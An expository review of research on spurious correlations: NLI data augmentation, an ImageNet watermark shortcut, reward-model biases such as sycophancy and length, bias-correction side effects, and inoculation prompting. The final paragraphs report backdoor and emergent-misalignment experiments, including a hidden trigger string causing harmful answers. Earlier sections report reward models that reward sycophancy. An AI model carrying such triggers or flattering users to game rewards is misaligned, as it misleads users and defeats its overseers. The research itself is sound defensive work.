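For text, the variety of edits to training examples matters more than their number. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) presents experiments by Joshi and He on natural language inference. They trained models on sentence pairs that people had rewritten to change the correct label, then tested them on a different dataset, MultiNLI. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy rose as they included more types of edit. Adding more rewrites from the same collection helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

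The rewrites also strengthened some existing shortcuts. Among pairs with a negation word, the share labelled as contradictions rose from 52% in the original data to 66% in the rewritten data. Among pairs that shared more than 90% of their words, the share in which one sentence follows from the other rose from 66% to 77%.

Alavi tested rewrites that preserve the label. The models were trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shared words. For example, "The lawyer visited the doctors" does not follow from "The doctors visited the lawyer", although the words are the same. Accuracy on HANS was 59.0% with standard training and 64.7% with all twelve available types of rewrite. Selecting rewrites by their effect on the model gave 62.4%, and proposing them from the model's mistakes gave 62.8%. The search through mistakes confirmed only stylistic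 features, so it missed the shortcut that HANS tests. If valid rewrites are easy to produce, using all of them avoids the risk of choosing the wrong ones.

When the shortcut is known, training can correct for it directly. In an earlier experiment that He describes, a simple model first learned to predict the label from suspected shortcut features alone, and the language model BERT then learned what the simple model did not capture. On HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, BERT's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 36.4 with standard training. It rose to 48.1 when the simple model used only the second sentence, and to 57.7 when it used hand-chosen features such as shared words. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

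Rare examples also matter in text. MultiNLI has only 727 training pairs in which the sentences share their words but the second does not follow from the first. According to He, pretrained models learned to handle HANS partly from these pairs, and removing them hurt much more than removing the same number of random examples. In a similar test, models had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Removing the rare pairs with the same words but different meanings lowered accuracy on a challenge set by 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for random removal.

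Even perfectly balanced data can fall short when the label depends on the attribute itself. Joshi and colleagues balanced a subset of MultiNLI so that word overlap no longer predicted the label. According to He, a model trained on pairs with high overlap still did poorly on pairs with low overlap. The same kind of balancing worked when the attribute was an added "!!". Removing the punctuation doesn't change the meaning, but pairs with low overlap require the model to recognise synonyms and paraphrases that were rare in its training data.

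## Tests of large pretrained vision and language models

Large pretrained models learn from hundreds of millions of images or a large part of the public internet, which is a reason to expect them to rely on fewer shortcuts. A collection of that size should include cows on beaches and waterbirds in forests, and a correlation in one source may be absent from another. Larger networks may also learn core features that smaller ones miss. A model such as CLIP can also classify images by comparing them with written descriptions, so it does not need to be trained on a small, skewed dataset for each new task.

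However, some correlations appear throughout the internet, so collecting more data from it does not remove them. Tests on ImageNet support parts of both arguments.

### A watermark that indicates cartons

Li and colleagues noticed that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one, and a ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of pictures across all 1,000 classes.

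To test whether models use the watermark, Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark with characters meaning "shortcut" over every validation image. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to 7.6%, and its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points. The wording differed from that in the training pictures, so the presence of a watermark was enough to cause these changes. Across all the models tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. The table shows results for some of the larger models.

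| Model | Training images | Accuracy lost (points) | Rise in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 26.7 | 40 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 6.1 | 34 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 3.5 | 30 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 400 million (LAION) | 4.9 | 12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion (LAION) | 3.6 | 16 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14 | 3.6 billion, then ImageNet | 3.1 | 18 |

Larger networks trained only on ImageNet lost about as little accuracy as CLIP, so most of the improvement in overall accuracy came without more data. The link between watermarks and cartons weakened mainly in models with more varied training data, but it did not disappear. Li and colleagues also found watermarked images of cartons in LAION, which could explain why CLIP learned the link.

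CLIP probably relies on this shortcut less than the overall drop in accuracy suggests. The average probability that the two ViT-L versions of CLIP gave to "carton" rose by no more than 0.03 percentage points, so they rarely mistook other objects for cartons. The watermark also covers part of each picture, which may explain much of their drop in accuracy. The carton figures are imprecise because the validation set has only 50 images per class, so a rise of 12 points is six images.

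### Several shortcuts in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also tested reliance on texture and background. To test texture, they measured how much accuracy models lost on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have the textures of paintings. To test background, they compared accuracy on objects placed on backgrounds typical of their class with accuracy on objects placed on backgrounds from random classes. The table compares pretrained models with models of the same architecture that received standard training. The accuracy on stylised images is calculated from the other results.

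| Model | Lost to watermark (points) | Lost to changed texture (points) | Accuracy on stylised images (%) | Lost to changed background (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet, standard training | 14.2 | 69.3 | 11.6 | 6.4 |
| RegNet, SEER (1 billion images) | 6.5 | 73.0 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| ViT-B/16, standard training | 6.7 | 62.6 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG, last layer trained | 7.8 | 67.3 | 14.6 | 10.4 |
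| ViT-B/16, SWAG, whole network fine-tuned | 5.4 | 67.0 | 18.3 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 4.6 | 65.2 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE with Last Layer Ensemble | 2.5 | 58.8 | 24.9 | 3.7 |

SEER more than halved the drop in accuracy from watermarks but did worse on texture and background. SWAG with only its last layer trained on ImageNet nearly doubled the drop from a changed background, but it reduced the drop on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 50.4 to 19.8 points.

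Li and colleagues conclude that many large models reduce some shortcuts and amplify others, but their measure exaggerates how much the models amplify the texture shortcut. It subtracts accuracy on stylised images from accuracy on ordinary ones, so a model that improves only on ordinary images appears to rely more on texture. This happened with MAE, which had the same accuracy on stylised images as standard training. Fine-tuned SWAG with a larger network was also classed as amplifying the texture shortcut, although its accuracy on stylised images rose from 18.2% to 24.6%.

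Correcting one shortcut by editing the training images had only small side effects, much weaker than those on UrbanCars. In a ResNet-50 with only its last layer retrained, adding random watermarks reduced the accuracy drop caused by watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points and raised the drop caused by changed backgrounds from 5.2 to 5.3. Style transfer reduced the accuracy drop caused by texture changes by 5.4 points, while the rise in carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three images.

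The Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final classifier for each type of edit, improved all the measures together. With the ResNet-50, it reduced the drop in accuracy to 6.2 points for watermarks, about 61 for texture and 3.8 for background, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 76%. The tests favour this method because two of its edits, watermarks and style transfer, closely match the changes in the test images. On renditions, which none of its edits imitates, it reduced the drop only from 56.2 to 54.9 points.

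### Vision-language models

These models, from 2023 and earlier, assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes, while newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested 15 of the newer models in 2025 on shortcuts that had caused errors in practice. The benchmark started from questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. People and models then picked out errors that seemed to come from a spurious correlation, and synthetic images helped to confirm the cause. The final benchmark covers 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one realistic question and ten synthetic ones.

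The best model answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4% and also helps with unfamiliar types of correlation. The low scores do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the benchmark was built from one model's failures. The tested models were available in mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

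### Measuring biases in reward models

The human preference data used to train language models contain many undesired attributes at once. Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If the reward model scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). They then train a language model to write answers with high scores. If preferred answers also tend to be longer or more confident, the reward model may learn to reward length or confidence, and the language model will learn to produce them.

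Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five such attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For 100 questions per attribute, they used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that attribute, and three people judged each pair. On average, the choices of four reward models differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

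The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have amplified these preferences. In the rewritten pairs, the five attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. However, people liked lists about as much as the models did, so not every preference for style is an error.

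Attempts to correct a known bias can also reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems and paired incorrect answers of ordinary length with correct answers that were either short (171 words on average) or long (477 words on average). An older reward model was more likely to pick the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was long, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

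All five reward models in that study also had other biases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise judged correctly, the models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Larger models may do this less often. Of two models from the same training pipeline, the one with 0.6 billion parameters favoured the user's answer in 43% of cases and the one with 8 billion in 24%.

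### Rewritten pairs and linear corrections

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct for each attribute by rewriting training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

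Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the edits always put the attribute in the rejected answer, creating the opposite correlation. Training against several biases together still improved results for length, jargon and vagueness without lowering general performance.

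Fein and colleagues removed each attribute's direction from the reward model's internal features. They estimated the direction as the average features of answers with the attribute minus the average features of matching answers without it. Removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together lowered accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

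This worked for length and expressions of uncertainty, and in some models for answer order, but not for sycophancy. Reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. The direction of agreement evidently contains useful information, as the word "not" does in natural language inference.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) constrains a reward in another way, by building it from scores on a written list of behaviours, so that each behaviour has a visible weight. When fitted to preferences that a language model had produced under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. Researchers can prevent this by requiring undesirable behaviours to have weights of zero or less. The constraint applies only to behaviours on the list, but a reward built from a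 list also has less capacity to learn biases not on it.

### What happens when a penalty shortens answers

A correction that works on fixed pairs of answers can have other effects once a language model is trained on the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in the answer. They did four training runs with each penalty.

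| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy under the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

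Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. But accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only four, so most of the growth in the gap between them came from the fall in accuracy. A length penalty also directly discourages hedges, because they add words.

They proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or does harm, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In a simplified version of their example, a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, which are unrelated in the test set. A correction removes length from the sum. Training a language model on the corrected reward instead of the original one changes the average of each remaining feature by −c/β, where c is the feature's correlation with length in the language model's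 own answers and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model.

With β = 1, if length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, the correction raises confidence by 0.5 standard deviations. If length and quality have a correlation of +0.5, the correction lowers quality by the same amount. Confidence rises even though the reward's weight on it has not changed, because the correction has removed an influence that was lowering it, as in Alavi's account of the Whac-a-Mole effect.

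Lamparth and colleagues found that a published correction for length reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a whole dataset from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt. When answers to the same prompt were compared, four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before.

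They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Twelve reported better results from the language model's own answers but did not check a stated set of other biases, and none gave enough evidence to rule out a shift from one bias to another.

### Editing several biases together

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, correct several attributes by changing only the reward model's last layer. Their list includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each attribute they estimate a direction C in the model's features, then change the last layer's weights w to

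w − λ(w·C / C·C)C.

With λ = 1, the new weights remove the direction's effect completely. The method chooses λ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it selects the attributes that seem to affect the scores most, without requiring labels for which answers people preferred.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of five reward models. The original models score below 50% on Arena-StyleConflict because its pairs set style against human preference.

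| Test | Original | One attribute corrected | Several corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

Most of the gain came from the first correction, and adding others helped on average. Language models trained on the corrected reward also gave shorter and less sycophantic answers than those trained on the original. Training Qwen3-4B on the original reward lengthened its answers from 274 to 331 words, while training on the corrected reward lengthened them to 285. A separate model rated 8% of answers as sycophantic after training on the original reward and 4% after training on the corrected one, and it rated the quality of the answers slightly higher with the corrected reward. Results for a Llama model were similar, except that quality did not change. Stated confidence and factual accuracy,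 the two measures that worsened under the length penalty, were not reported for these comparisons.

### Attributes that nobody has tested

Changing one attribute of an input and leaving the rest alone can show that a model relies on that attribute, but not how many others it uses. ImageNet had been a standard benchmark for more than a decade before Li and colleagues reported the watermark. Fein and colleagues found that reward models were sensitive to the order of answers and to the writing styles of particular language models. Earlier studies of reward models had not examined either attribute in this way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type to these attributes.

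Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend that studies claim only "no substitution within the measured panel", where the panel is the set of attributes a study has tracked. Testing one attribute at a time can still miss failures on combinations of attributes in the panel, as in the earlier example with twenty weak attributes.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction, used only during training, that asks for the undesired trait. This is meant to make the model associate the trait with the instruction instead of adopting it generally. The technique resembles the method in which a simple model first learns the shortcut and a second model learns what remains.

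In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Because every answer had both traits, balancing groups would have been impossible. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals less reliably when the instruction was about Spanish, but a smaller Qwen model did not have this problem.

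Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the same idea to a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews. In their training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the correlation. In the best case, adding an instruction to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Vaguer instructions worked less well, and instructions that named a different attribute, such as food, did much worse.

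The instruction must therefore identify the right attribute, and small differences in wording can matter. Wichers and colleagues trained another model on conversations in which it praised users for their solutions, which were always correct. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later agreement with wrong solutions, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise, but mostly left agreement with wrong solutions unchanged or increased it.

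Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing instructions that produce the undesired trait in the model before training. Across their experiments, how strongly an instruction produced the trait correlated with its later effectiveness at 0.57 to 0.90, except in one model that did not follow the instructions at all. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to produce harmful traits, possibly because the model refuses, and that some traits are hard to produce with any prompt.

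*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the instruction only to examples that contain the undesired trait and giving the other examples neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions. The goal is to preserve desired traits, but the method requires knowing which examples contain the undesired one, information that group labels would provide.

Less specific instructions sometimes work. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data with a backdoor, a hidden string of characters that triggered harmful answers. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" without identifying the string largely prevented it from working. Instructions that mentioned no trigger were much less effective. Inoculation does not erase what a model has learned. After fine-tuning on insecure code, an inoculated model gave far fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions, but the prompt "You write insecure code"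 could still bring them back.
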